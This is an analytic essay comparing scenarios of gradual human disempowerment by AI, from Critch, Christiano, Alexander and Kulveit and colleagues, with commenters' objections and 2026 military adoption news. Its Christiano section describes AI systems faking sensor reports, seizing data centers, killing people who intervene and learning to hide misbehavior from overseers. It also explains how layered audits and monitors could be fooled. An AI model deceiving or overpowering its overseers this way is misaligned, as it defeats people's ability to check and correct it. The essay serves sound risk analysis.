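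Carl Shulman thought the stories underrate governments. He argued that a few powerful states could force a slowdown, and that there are few enough of them to negotiate. If their AI advisers were honest, they would warn leaders that everyone, including the leaders, was about to die. Critch was less confident. He saw at least a 10 percent chance that two or more cultures would race each other into giving up control this century until humanity died out, and at most about a 3 percent chance that a single power would take over the world.

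Rohin Shah thought the story would no longer be very plausible if AI systems did what their owners wanted, or if people could coordinate, and Critch agreed. That seems the fairest reading of the exchange, because Critch gave a believable account of how owners might lose their veto, but not of why software that cared about them would then let them starve.

### The ascended economy

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whom Critch credits with coining the term "ascended economy", worried about much the same question in 2016. *Ascended Economy?*, a post on his blog Slate Star Codex, starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor wants to improve the world, the workers want to support their families, the chief executive wants a yacht and the shareholders are saving for retirement. At the end of the chain, a mother buys a car to take her child to soccer practice.

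Alexander then removes these people one after another. The company replaces the inventor with an algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with business-running software. An automated venture capital fund buys the shares. Finally, the soccer moms are gone too, and the batteries power trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. Replacing each member of staff makes sense for a profit-seeking company, but together the changes remove everyone who had some other reason for the company to exist. Engineering goes first here, as in 1b, though Alexander doesn't claim the order matters.

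He wasn't entirely convinced by the idea himself. A mining company could in principle turn steel into mining robots while a steel company turned mining robots into steel, and the two could trade forever without any human customer. But the first companies have to sell to people, the next can sell to those companies, and so on, so everything should ultimately serve somebody. People should likewise be the "stockholders of last resort", even if they own a factory through many automated funds. He asked whether this was right. If it is, a closed loop could form only by accident or because somebody rich wanted one.

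Alexander thought accidents were possible. There might be a hundred layers of companies between a mine and a person, each slightly wrong about what the next one needs, and the final result could be far from what the person wanted. If each layer preserved 99 percent of the purpose passed to it, only about 37 percent would remain after a hundred layers. He also mentioned a real case in which two pricing algorithms reacted to each other until a book about fly genetics cost more than $20 million. That loop served no human purpose, but it had no mines or robots to sustain it.

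The first reader to comment objected that nobody could replace the consumers. Even if AI made nearly everyone's work obsolete, the reader argued, a few million very rich people would still own the first AI systems and want things from them. This is close to Christiano's point about shareholders. Alexander himself expected that superintelligent AI would probably appear in a laboratory before anybody could build such an economy.

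### Critch's later stories

Critch retold the production web with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, in *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), and changed the order of events. Management software still comes first and engineering software follows, but AI and robots become able to do almost any job within a few years, and nearly every company has either automated fully or gone out of business before the self-contained web appears. In 1a, the web formed before most of its workers lost their jobs. In *TASRA*, freight and logistics companies join the web, and banks play no part in the story.

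The companies' goals also changed between the two versions. In 2021, Critch said they were loosely "maximizing production". In 2023, they pursue a mixture of profitability, size, market share and social status, which the software learned by imitating human business leaders. This partly answers Christiano, because the software copied what executives did, which may never have been quite what shareholders wanted. The 2023 ending is also less certain. In the best case, people manage to shut the web down and then endure decades of economic dislocation, perhaps with famine.

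Critch and Russell use the "flash crash" of 2010 to show that automated systems can cause harm without anyone being in charge. Trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market in minutes, though people were able to reverse the damage afterwards. Critch and Russell compare a society that could no longer reverse such damage to the ants that feed on acacia trees, some of which lose the ability to digest anything else and end up as the tree's guards. They propose an institution that would keep checking whether people could still shut down or redirect the automated economy.

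In another of their stories, governments do delegate. Neighboring states use mediation software to negotiate laws and treaties. The software learns to keep its users coming back, so it settles quarrels between individual officials while making the treaties more and more complicated. Eventually the governments can't conduct foreign affairs without it. International trade slowly declines, and wars become more frequent.

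Governments delegate more to AI in a story by Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*. Language models take over business correspondence by 2026, and humanoid robots become common assistants from 2027. As people argue over whether robots deserve rights, politicians begin using AI advisers and all but promise the public that they will follow whatever the advisers recommend. The advisers then in effect make the decisions, although humans still hold office. In some countries, AI systems later win the right to run for election. Robots join the workforce as legal persons only in 2030, and take over nearly all the work that people still do.

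This order is very different from 1a, because AI enters politics before it takes the remaining jobs. Yet people still lose their influence as workers, as consumers and finally as voters. Landowners then find that solar panels earn more than crops, and most people starve. The story fits Critch's view that the order makes little difference, but a writer who holds that view would naturally write a story that fits it. Critch and Tsimerman present their stories as possibilities to avoid, not as inevitable.

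### Industrial dehumanization

By 2024, Critch was much more pessimistic and had a different explanation. In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), he put the chance that humanity would survive the development of AI at about 15 percent. The other 85 percent has two parts:

- A 35 percent chance that people lose control of one of the first AI systems with general human-level abilities, and die out as a result. He placed 28 of these percentage points before 2030.
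- A further 50 percent chance that people keep control at first but then gradually cede the Earth to AI. He placed 40 of these points between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050.

He calls the second path industrial dehumanization. Companies automate a set of industries that can together sustain an economy without people, and that economy then kills people through pollution, the loss of resources, armed conflict or all three. The two probabilities can be added because he counts any extinction that begins with a loss of control toward the first, even if automated industry does the killing. The figures are his own judgment, and he describes no model behind them. They are far higher than the ones he gave Shulman in 2021, though he defined the categories slightly differently then.

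In the 2021 stories, nobody wants the outcome. In 2024, Critch expects between 1 and 10 percent of people to accept it willingly, an attitude he calls successionism. He says that more than 1 percent of the AI developers he has talked to, and perhaps as many as 10 percent, seem comfortable with AI replacing humanity. This is his impression from hundreds of conversations with colleagues, not a survey finding, but it suggests a new answer to Christiano's question. The software could obey its owners perfectly and people could still die out, if enough of the powerful owners didn't mind.

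Critch therefore focuses on industries that serve people but are of no use to machines, listing healthcare, agriculture, food science, education, entertainment and environmental restoration. An economy of machines needs mines, power stations and factories, but not hospitals or schools. As long as the industries on his list stay rich and influential, some businesses have a financial interest in keeping people alive. He wants them to lobby for humanity, much as other industries lobby for rules that suit them. He chose to work on healthcare himself, with a company that helps patients gather their medical records and prepare for appointments.

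This plan depends on whom the hospitals serve, not on whether people or AI systems run them, so a society could hand over nearly all its medical work to AI and still keep a human economy. On this view, the important sequence is the order in which industries lose their human customers. Critch thought that healthcare might disappear in the 2030s.

Several readers of the LessWrong version of Critch's 2024 essay doubted that the plan could work. One asked how people could keep influencing the rules without economic, political or military power. Critch replied that they couldn't, and that keeping some economic or political power was the whole point. Another argued that machine industries can grow so much faster that anything specific to humans would soon be too small to matter. A third was more hopeful, reasoning that most power belongs to people who would strongly oppose extinction. This reader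 thought the hard part would be getting those people to agree that extinction was coming and on what to do about it.

### Two posts from 2026

Ammann accepts that something like the production web could happen, and calls it "competitive erosion", in which competition wears away everything that doesn't help anyone win. But she questions whether groups that protect human values must lose. Many useful agreements never happen because finding out the facts, working out what one wants, bargaining and checking that others keep their word take too much effort. She thinks AI could make all of this far easier, and that groups able to cooperate might then outcompete groups that can't.

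Critch's boards would benefit from negotiating software they trusted and hardware that could prove nobody was cheating. They all want to keep their meetings with the automated chief executive, but they give them up because they can't make a deal or be sure that rivals would honor it. With these tools, they might be able to keep the meetings. If so, the order of delegation would matter after all, because the tools would have to arrive before the boards gave up their veto. Ammann's plan also depends on AI systems that faithfully represent people, which was Christiano's concern, and on defending being easier than attacking. Her best guess is that defending is easier, but she says it is an empirical question.

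*The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, a LessWrong post from March 2026, takes nearly the opposite view of people's abilities. It argues that most stories of AI catastrophe need an extremely clever AI because they assume fairly sensible people. It says Critch's and Christiano's stories come closest to taking human incompetence seriously, though neither treats it as a subject in its own right. Its own examples include companies that leave out a safety technique because it adds 2 percent to costs, and officials who order a lab to switch off its safety filters.

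On this reading, the production web doesn't need competition as fierce as Critch describes. A small saving would be enough to make a careless company give up control, even if it could easily afford to keep it. This would also weaken Christiano's argument from savings rates, which shows that looking after people is affordable but not that companies would choose to pay for it. One commenter replied that incompetence could also stop the process early. Careless use of AI might cause disasters that disrupt chip factories and research labs but leave many people alive, and an automated economy can't keep growing without new chips.

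## "Another (outer) alignment failure story": industry, finance and defense together

Armies play almost no part in Critch's production web. In *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, which Christiano posted a week later, the US Department of Defense is already taking advice from AI in the first paragraph of the story.

The story opens during a boom in which machine learning systems run factories, warehouses, shipping and construction. Others help write code, design factories and their robots, and invest in companies based on complicated forecasts and machine-written audits. Nobody knows whether the boom is a bubble, but investors can see huge solar farms going up and want a share. Defense contractors use machine learning to design drones, and the Defense Department uses it to help decide what to buy and how to deploy it. People expect software to manage the drones in battle because the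 fighting would be too fast for any human to follow.

Christiano describes all this as a single scene, with no time words to put factories before drones. He does put the later events in order:

1. People stop understanding what happens in the factories, the investment funds and the war plans, and start judging them by results.
2. Factories mostly make parts for other automated factories. Human chief executives get their talking points from software. Automated procurement systems buy weapons from fully automated contractors, and even the people in charge of the army can't understand it.
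3. Drones become so common, and so hard to trace to an owner, that every city needs automated defenses against theft, kidnapping and extortion.
4. New rules make attacks traceable. They depend on automated regulators, automated law enforcement and a great deal of surveillance, none of which people really understand. Treaties between states forbid some of the worst offenses, and people know the treaties work only because nobody is dying.
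5. Machines corrupt or destroy the sensors that people rely on, seize data centers, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. Every report still shows that all is well.

In this story, people hand over defense before regulation and policing, which respond to drones that the boom has made common.

### Judging by results

At first, people can more or less make sense of everything. Later, they can no longer tell why one robot design is better than another. The case for an investment depends on strange predictions about the price of electricity. Nobody can picture a war in which each side has to shoot down billions of drones while disrupting the other's communications. So people check what they still can, much as they relied on proxies in Christiano's 2019 post. Each check fails early on, and people repair it each time.

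| Sector | What people check | Early failure | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Account balances | An AI adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme | A large penalty if the gains turn out to be fraudulent |
| Industry | Product sales and audited earnings | A factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist | Corrected figures replace the false ones, with a penalty |
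| Defense | Whether US cities stay safe in war games | Drones let the enemy take a city and corrupt the communications coming out of it | Satellites and other independent sources |

In the war game, people score the drones' software on whether the city appears safe, based on messages from the city. The software can score well by defending the city or by making the messages look right after the city has fallen. Once people discover the trick, they also check satellite pictures.

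An example with invented numbers illustrates why this repair works and how it could later fail. Suppose defending the city takes the software 100 units of effort, and faking one source of information takes 20. With three sources, faking them all takes 60, so cheating is easier. With ten sources it takes 200, so defending the city is easier. Then a new generation of software can fake a source with 5 units. Faking all ten now takes 50, while defending the city still takes about 100 because the attackers have improved too. People would need more than twenty sources to make cheating harder than defending the city again.

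In the story, people keep adding checks. They audit the auditors, back up each camera with a hundred others, and train systems to predict what all the sensors should show, to expose anything odd. This works for a long time. But machines eventually build the sensors and the communications network, so people can't rule out a flaw that affects all the sensors at once. AI can design more sensors, but only to improve measurements people already know how to make. People have to think of a new kind of trick before they can catch it, and they think far too slowly to keep up with the automated world.

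People also train watchdog systems, whose warnings are sound for a while and lead to real changes. But a system trained to find frightening stories can always find one, and eventually nobody can tell which ones are real. One AI auditor reports no problem, while another, trained to be more skeptical, reports a problem that it can't demonstrate in a way people would understand. Even people who take a factory apart can't tell whether it was making consumer goods or weapons.

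In the comments, a reader asked why some inspector AI wouldn't earn a large reward by exposing the plan to seize the cameras. Christiano agreed that people would train systems to explain such risks. For the plan to succeed, it would have to seem harmless even after those systems had pointed out every possible problem. It might, for example, involve machines whose behavior people couldn't follow or could test only through prohibitively expensive experiments. He said this was one of the big ways the story was more pessimistic than his usual view. It is probably the story's weakest point, because the ending requires every honest explanation to fail.

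Two years later, Christiano (2023), in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, gave another reason why repairs might not last. If people penalize an AI system for disabling a server, it could learn to leave servers alone, or to make sure no human finds out when it disables one. Either behavior would avoid the next penalty, and he didn't know which one training would produce. If people penalized every failure they caught, systems might learn that misbehavior succeeds only when it is too big to correct. He put the probability of outcomes like this in the "tens of percent", and thought that if the danger was real, laboratory experiments would probably show it in advance.

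In the comments on the 2021 story, Critch asked whether the fault lay in the individual machines or in the system they formed. Christiano answered that every machine in the story was misaligned. Each one looks for actions that people will later judge to be good, whether or not people get what they want. The word "outer" in the title refers to this kind of failure, in which AI systems pursue what their training rewarded, but the training rewarded the wrong thing. Critch, by contrast, explains the production web mainly by the pressure on companies to compete. In Christiano's story, competition keeps people using the machines, but the bad ending comes from the machines' own aims.

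### Defense as a sector, and as a reason not to stop

The armed forces start at the first step on the scale of delegation, where AI advises them on purchases and deployment. By the middle of the story, officers still formally command the army, but automated systems equip it and nobody in charge understands it. Christiano needed no new mechanism to put defense near the start, because a general who sees safe cities in a war game is in much the same position as an investor who sees a growing account balance.

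If anything, the general is worse off than the investor in the story, who discovers the Ponzi scheme by trying to withdraw the money. A general can compare one simulation with another, or add satellites to an exercise, but only a war would show whether the drones can protect a city.

Defense also explains why people don't stop the boom. Midway through the story, they still understand enough to shut down the new factories while experts work out what is going on, and many are scared and might like to. But a country that did this alone would be accepting "military irrelevance", and its own AI systems can show it convincing forecasts of what would happen if China carried on. The defense establishment is among the most frightened groups because it has no idea what a war would look like, but its top priority is to make sure the boom goes as fast in the United States as in China.

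A pause sets a country back further when everything is growing quickly. If two countries' military production grows by 3 percent a year and one of them pauses its growth for two years, it ends up about 6 percent behind. If production doubles every six months, the same pause leaves its rival producing 16 times as much. These growth rates are invented, but they show why a country that could pause with little risk early on might not dare to later.

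Two countries that stopped together would avoid this problem. One reader suggested using AI negotiators to arrange an international halt while people could still shut the factories down, with AI-designed surveillance to enforce it. Christiano thought this was feasible, and possibly the easiest way to avoid the failure in his story. The treaties in his story come later and ban only some of the worst offenses, and by then people can't tell what the treaties really do. An agreement to stop would therefore have to come while people could still check it themselves.

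Some of this had begun to happen by 2026. Vincent (2026), in *How AI agents are informing JIATF-401's procurement plans after Falcon Peak*, describes a US military task force that buys defenses against drones. Its director can ask an AI system for a radar that costs no more than $15,000 and detects small drones between one and four kilometers away. The system then ranks the products the military has tested. People still decide what to buy, so this is the first step on the scale, as is Christiano's opening scene.

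The fear of falling behind is even easier to find. In a January 2026 memo on AI strategy, the Department of War (2026), as the US Department of Defense now calls itself, told its senior leaders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memo doesn't define alignment, so the department may have meant something narrower than Christiano does. The memo also calls for faster work on AI-enabled simulation, and says the department will decide which AI projects to keep funding mainly by measuring usage and "mission impact". Those measurements are supposed to come from continuous trials in the field, which are harder to game than a simulation, but the department would still be judging projects by their results.

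According to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*, the US Navy's strategy makes the same trade-off between speed and alignment. The Pentagon's generative AI platform had 1.5 million daily users in June 2026, up from 80,000 at its launch in December 2025. They used it for everything from office work to military planning and combat operations, so the total is a poor measure of how many decisions the military has handed over to AI.

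A military that wants to automate quickly may not be able to. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) uses autonomous drones to illustrate eight bottlenecks to the rapid transformation the Pentagon wants. In December, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that officials were still setting deadlines for a new command the defense secretary had proposed two months earlier. Christiano's story has no such delays. His army automates about as smoothly as his warehouses, which may be too fast even if he is right about the pressure.

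### How likely Christiano thought it was

The story has harder technical problems, a more competent society and a worse outcome than Christiano expected. He put it at perhaps the "10-20th percentile" on each, meaning he gave a 10 to 20 percent chance to things being at least that extreme. If the three were independent, the chance of all of them together would be between 0.1 and 0.8 percent. Christiano didn't do this calculation, and the three aren't independent, since harder technical problems make a bad outcome more likely. The result gives only a rough sense of how unusual he thought the combination was.

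A commenter pointed out that it seems odd for a more competent society to have a worse outcome. Christiano replied that he mainly expected people to have much longer to work on these problems than they do in the story, and to make much more progress. He also thought it was unrealistic that the story's AI systems generalize so faithfully from their training. If they had picked up some other goal, they would probably turn on people sooner.

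Christiano guessed that the shift from a world that already seems "kind of weird" to one where technology advances too fast for people to follow would take between 3 and 30 years, depending largely on where you start counting. The story is set near the 3-year end, which felt a bit fast to him. He thought a much slower version would be significantly less scary because people would have time to solve the problems. Regulation could slow the shift, and competition between the United States and China could speed it up. The estimate covers the whole transformation, not how long any one sector would take to automate.

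Christiano also doubted that society would be as competent and united as it is in this story. In another family of stories he thought likely, everything becomes a mess much earlier, with people yelling at each other while AI systems commit fraud and steal. Civilization then collapses before anyone can build the elaborate system of sensors and audits that keeps this story going for so long.

### A story without a war

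One commenter asked why the story contains war games but no major war. Wars have been common in history, and rapid technological change can give one side an advantage or lead it to believe it has one. Nuclear weapons may have helped prevent a major war for seventy years, but the long peace might also have been luck, and somebody might learn to shoot down the missiles.

Christiano answered that he had mostly followed the recent trend of peace. He accepted that luck might explain some of it, and thought a war might break out before the boom began. He also said the boom would feel much shorter than seventy years to the people living through it, leaving less time for a war to start. That is reasonable, but the peace of the past seventy years didn't involve armies that their own commanders couldn't understand, or rivals who expected to become irrelevant if they fell a few years behind.

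Because there has been no war in the story, nobody has seen a real test of whether the drones defend cities or only appear to. People are scared partly because of this and because they know a war would be over very quickly. An early war might expose the problem while people could still fix it.

Christiano suggested in 2019 that a war could also set off a cascade of failures. His 2023 talk again listed fighting a war among the jobs AI systems would do, along with running warehouses, writing code and trading. He thought each system might behave well as long as it expected the others to stop it from misbehaving. A hot war would make problems harder for people to notice and correct, and he named it as one of the shocks that could lead many systems to turn against people at once.

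## "Gradual Disempowerment": the economy, culture and the state

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose control even if each AI system faithfully does the job somebody gave it. In Christiano's 2021 story, by contrast, every machine is pursuing the wrong thing. Kulveit and colleagues published a shorter version of their paper in July 2025 at ICML, a large machine learning conference.

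Kulveit and colleagues use the word "alignment" for institutions as well as AI systems. An institution is aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want, whether or not it is just. People keep institutions aligned partly through explicit control, meaning deliberate acts such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. Institutions also have implicit alignment because they need people's labor, taxes and cooperation. A factory owner who cares nothing for the workers still has to pay them enough to turn up, and a dictator still needs people to staff the secret police. Kulveit and colleagues think implicit alignment matters more, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it.

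Their argument has six claims:

1. Large systems such as economies and governments broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep these systems aligned explicitly, through votes and purchases, and implicitly, because the systems can't run without them.
3. If the systems need less human work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. The systems already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI may chase those rewards more effectively than people do.
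5. Trouble in one system can make the others worse.
6. If several systems drift far enough, people will no longer be able to command resources or influence events, and may not even be able to keep themselves alive.

In Kulveit and colleagues' account, dependence on people has not stopped governments from seizing property, revoking rights or committing genocide. But people kept some influence over those governments, which eventually collapsed if they couldn't meet basic human needs. A government or an economy that ran on AI might survive without meeting those needs.

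### The economy

Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US GDP, and for over a century about 60 percent of GDP has gone to labor. (The two shares overlap because one measures spending and the other measures income.) Kulveit and colleagues take these figures as evidence that the economy consists mostly of people making things for other people. Farmers, shippers and baristas provide coffee because they want wages, and customers can afford it because someone else pays for their work.

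Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people the more complicated ones. A calculator does the arithmetic, but a person decides what to calculate. AI could do both, and then a displaced worker may have no better job to move up to. The paper describes four pressures on companies to adopt it:

- Companies that insist on close human oversight lose business to companies that don't.
- A person takes years to train, while a company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power and run it day and night.
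- Employers have to deal with minimum wages, safety rules and social security contributions, and few comparable rules or costs apply to AI.
- People and companies stop investing in skills that they expect AI to have soon.

The last pressure can take effect before the software works well. If students expect AI to take over translation, fewer of them will train as translators, and a few years later employers may use the software because they can't find translators.

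People will probably compete with other people who use AI before they compete with AI alone, according to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models. A team of people and AI might win business by being faster, even if its work reflects human values less well than work by people alone. Important work could then drift from what people value while people are still formally doing it.

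An invented example shows how a falling labor share could affect households and the government. Suppose a country's income triples as AI takes over the work. The poorer 90 percent of households earn 70 percent of all wages and own 10 percent of the capital. The government taxes wages at 30 percent and capital income at 20 percent.

| | Start | Midway | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| National income | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
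| Labor's share | 60% | 30% | 5% |
| Wages | 600 | 600 | 150 |
| Income from capital | 400 | 1,400 | 2,850 |
| Income of the poorer 90%, before tax | 460 | 560 | 390 |
| Their share of national income | 46% | 28% | 13% |
| Tax revenue | 260 | 460 | 615 |
| Part of tax revenue that comes from wages | 69% | 39% | 7% |

Midway, total wages haven't fallen, and most households are 22 percent better off than at the start. But they receive a much smaller share of the country's income, so companies have less reason to make what these households want. By the late stage, the same households are 15 percent poorer than at the start, even though the country is three times as rich. The government's revenue has more than doubled by then, and hardly any of it depends on whether people have jobs.

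The government could easily afford to restore the living standards of the poorer 90 percent. Bringing their total income back to 460 would cost 70, or about 11 percent of its revenue. But restoring their 46 percent share of national income would cost 990, which is more than all the tax it collects.

Some economic theory supports the direction of these numbers. Restrepo (2025), an economist at Yale, modeled an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work. In the model, labor's share of GDP falls toward zero as the economy keeps growing, but wages settle above zero, at the value of the computing power needed to do the same work.

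People still own everything in the invented country, and the richest tenth of households end up with 87 percent of the income. So the table shows most people losing influence to a few other people rather than humanity losing influence to AI. Much of the criticism of the paper starts from this difference.

### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" to cover beliefs, values and habits as well as art and media. They treat these roughly as biologists treat species, asking which spread and which die out. Some, such as a recipe or a good way of settling disputes, spread because they help the people who adopt them, while others spread by exploiting people's weaknesses, as a parasite does.

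Even harmful ideas used to need people to hold and spread them. A belief that badly weakened a community tended to disappear as that community lost out to its neighbors. A sect that told its members to stop eating, for example, would soon die out. But AI systems could keep writing, translating and discussing the sect's sermons among themselves after the last member had died. If AI systems created, spread and consumed an idea themselves, its survival would no longer depend on how people fared.

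Kulveit and colleagues give a small, mostly harmless example. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes took on a moody, occasionally hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later AI models. A few lines of prompting could then make another company's model behave like Sydney. People did most of the spreading, so the example shows only that a pattern can survive partly because AI systems reproduce it easily.

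Even without much competition between companies, there would be pressure to hand culture over to AI, partly because it can offer patience and affection that many people can't get from anyone else. Societies took decades to learn about spam and social media addiction, and they have had much less time to learn about convincing fake videos or artificial romantic partners. As more cultural discussion passes through AI, doing without it may become as impractical as going to court without a lawyer. AI can also test new stories and slogans very quickly, so harmful ones could become more effective faster than people learn to resist them.

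### Taxes, force and law

Governments that depend on their citizens' taxes have reason to keep those citizens productive and fairly cooperative. Political scientists call a country that lives mainly on outside income, such as oil revenue, a "rentier state." Its rulers don't have to bargain with taxpayers, and they can use the money to keep the elite and the army loyal. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could put other governments in a similar position, since most of their revenue would come from AI profits.

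*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same comparison to argue that governments should start taxing AI before they lose the incentive to look after people. It also wrongly asserts that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Both governments spend heavily on their citizens, who can't vote their rulers out. This fits *Gradual Disempowerment* better than poverty would, because that paper is mainly about influence. Norway is a harder case for the comparison, since it has earned a great deal from oil and remained a democracy. But it was a democracy before it found oil, and it still needs its people to work and pay taxes.

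A government also depends on its security apparatus, meaning its police, intelligence services and armed forces. Human soldiers and police restrain a government in two ways. If it does too much harm to them, or to the part of the population they come from, they can overthrow it or stand aside while others do. They can also refuse particular orders, as when a whole force refuses to move against a crowd or one officer declines to shoot.

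Automation weakens both restraints. Drones have no relatives among the public, so a government can harm the public without its drones turning against it. They will also carry out any order unless someone has built them to refuse some, and a government that wants obedience has little reason to ask for that. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to appeal to rulers, because AI systems that stay under control don't take bribes, build their own power bases or object on principle.

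The restraints could weaken long before automation is complete. Suppose a government needs 10,000 police officers to clear protesters from its capital. Some officers will have friends among the protesters, and it is hard to find 10,000 people who will obey every order. If machines allow 200 officers to do the same job, the government can pick the most loyal and pay them extremely well.

People have historically kept revolution as a last resort, but Kulveit and colleagues think AI surveillance could let a government predict and stop unrest before officials feel any pressure. They also expect competition between countries to push governments to adopt military AI early, though they write little else about defense.

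In the legal system, AI could help write laws, interpret them and eventually decide cases. If politicians ask AI which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law means, they have no independent way to judge the answers. They might say they were only taking advice, the first step on the scale of delegation, but in practice they would be close to the last step, where people have no working veto. Citizens might need AI even to find out what the law requires of them.

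### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between people who have lost most of their relative influence and people who can no longer look after themselves at all.

| | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People live well on investments or government payments, but AI makes a growing share of the decisions | AI outbids people for land, energy and raw materials, and necessities become unaffordable |
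| Culture | Human art flourishes but has little influence on the wider culture | People can't follow the culture around them, or they become tools in its conflicts |
| State | Crime and corruption fall, and elections continue but decide little | The government treats people as a risk to manage, under laws they can't understand |

"Gradual Disempowerment" compares relative disempowerment in culture to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern technology has helped Indigenous artists produce remarkable work and reach more people, but their cultures remain marginal in the countries where they live.

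A society could stay in the left-hand column for a long time while looking prosperous by every usual measure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that disempowerment is permanent only if people have also lost every realistic way to regain their influence. By that definition, a country that automated its ministries but kept enough trained officials to run them might still be able to recover.

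### When one system tries to repair another

Governments regulate markets, and public opinion influences governments. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these connections, which might let one healthy system rescue another, can also spread harm. The tobacco industry used its money for decades to influence both public policy and the public's view of smoking. Companies that profit from replacing people with AI could likewise spend some of the profit on lobbying and advertising, win looser rules, and then profit more. The paper calls this mutual reinforcement.

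Successfully fixing one system can also cause trouble by shifting the burden onto another. In the invented country, the government can give the poorer households the 70 they need to return to their old income. But these households used to supply most of the government's revenue, and they have lost the economic influence that came with that. The government now has some influence over them, because they depend on it for 15 percent of their income.

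David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, described where this might lead in an interview with 80,000 Hours. If everyone lived on a basic income from the government, people could get ahead only by persuading it to give their own group more, so many would in effect become full-time activists. They might also have to compete with virtual beings who seemed more sympathetic. The resources that support one person could perhaps run millions of these beings, and keeping a "legacy human" alive might come to look irresponsible.

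Culture and the state can shift burdens onto each other in the same way. Officials who protect people from harmful AI content gain power over what people read. Giving voters more direct control over the government makes the government more vulnerable to AI's influence on their opinions.

Tom Davidson, who has studied how AI could help a small group seize power, suggested a way around part of this in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). A government could tax AI, give everyone a lump sum, and require them to invest it and spend only the returns. At a 5 percent return, the invented country's poorer households would need a lump sum of 1,400 to produce 70 a year, and after that they wouldn't need yearly payments. The lump sum equals a little over two years of late-stage tax revenue.

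Kulveit replied to Davidson that property is secure only while a state is willing to enforce property rights. Davidson pointed out that this is already true today. But someone answering on Kulveit's behalf noted that a worker who loses their savings can still earn wages, while a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. Davidson's plan would therefore make people less dependent on annual budgets, but they would still rely on courts and police that no longer needed them.

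### Would loyal AI protect its owners?

Christiano objected to Critch's story of automated companies that if AI systems did what their owners wanted, the owners could tell the systems to look after the owners' interests. Davidson extends this objection to the whole of society.

Davidson agrees that people could stop earning wages, but argues that they could still have income. If AI systems earn nothing, everything they produce goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems earn wages, companies can keep making copies until the wages barely cover the cost of running one, which leaves the systems little to save. If they still earn more than that, governments can tax the surplus.

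Davidson finds it even harder to see how AI would disempower presidents and the heads of AI companies. Perhaps a few dozen people control the leading countries and companies. With honest AI advisers, they would know what was coming, and they have to deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. He expects most people to lose influence to this small group. He guesses that all humans losing power, even though AI reliably does what people want, is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He wrote this in rough notes after a couple of days with the paper. Duvenaud is far more pessimistic and puts the chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100 at 70 to 80 percent.

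Other writers have also expected the owners to keep their wealth and power. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that AI that replaces labor would entrench those who already have power and weaken society's reasons to care about everyone else. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarizes a version of this argument in which everyone has an equally good AI investment adviser and earns the same return. A family with a millionth of the world's wealth would then keep that share forever, however fast the economy grew.

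Kulveit and colleagues had already cited an argument that owning capital isn't enough. Beren Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, compares people in an AI economy to landowning aristocrats before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned almost all the capital and controlled politics, yet within 100 to 200 years they had become minor players at best. Millidge sees several reasons why people could follow them:

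- The valuable kind of capital changes. Factories replaced farmland, and computing power or AI systems could replace much of what people own now.
- Most growth happens in new companies, and outsiders often can't invest in them.
- Owners can't tell in advance what a new business will be worth, so they charge too little for their capital and some of the gains go to others.
- Managers know far more about a company than its shareholders do. AI managers would know more still, and would act faster.

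Small losses to newcomers add up over many rounds of growth. If 1 percent of the wealth passes to newcomers in each round, the original owners have half of it left after 69 rounds. Millidge suspects that incumbents today capture less than half of the new value. If they lost half their share in each round, they would have about 6 percent of the wealth left after four rounds.

The second problem on Millidge's list already exists. In the 2025 exchange with Davidson, the person who answered for Kulveit pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, even with AI advisers.

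Still, the wealth that the aristocrats missed went to other people. For humanity to lose its share, AI systems would have to own things themselves, and Millidge concedes that companies have little direct reason to build AI that works for itself. He thinks such AI could arise through mistakes, hostile people or a slow increase in autonomy. His point about managers is stronger because it doesn't require AI to own anything. Shareholders could keep all their shares and still not know what their companies were doing.

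Kulveit asks whom the loyal AI is loyal to. If a government's AI systems serve the institution, its leaders may end up approving decisions that no person really made. Systems that served the president personally would make the president a dictator, which both citizens and the rest of the state would fight. He therefore assumes that institutions will have AI that serves the institution. His example of the result is Britain's tax office, which still collects money in the king's name although the king has no real say in how it is spent.

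Duvenaud also used kings in his interview as an example of people who began with absolute power and ended up as figureheads. One reader objected that kings hadn't lost their power quietly. The English beheaded Charles I and overthrew James II, the French beheaded Louis XVI, and later British monarchs gave up the rest of their power knowing this.

Davidson asked why leaders wouldn't notice that they were becoming figureheads and change the AI's goals. Another of the paper's authors thought they might notice and accept it. A leader might agree to be rich and powerful for a hundred years and let AI take over afterward. Leaders who refused such deals could lose to rivals who took them.

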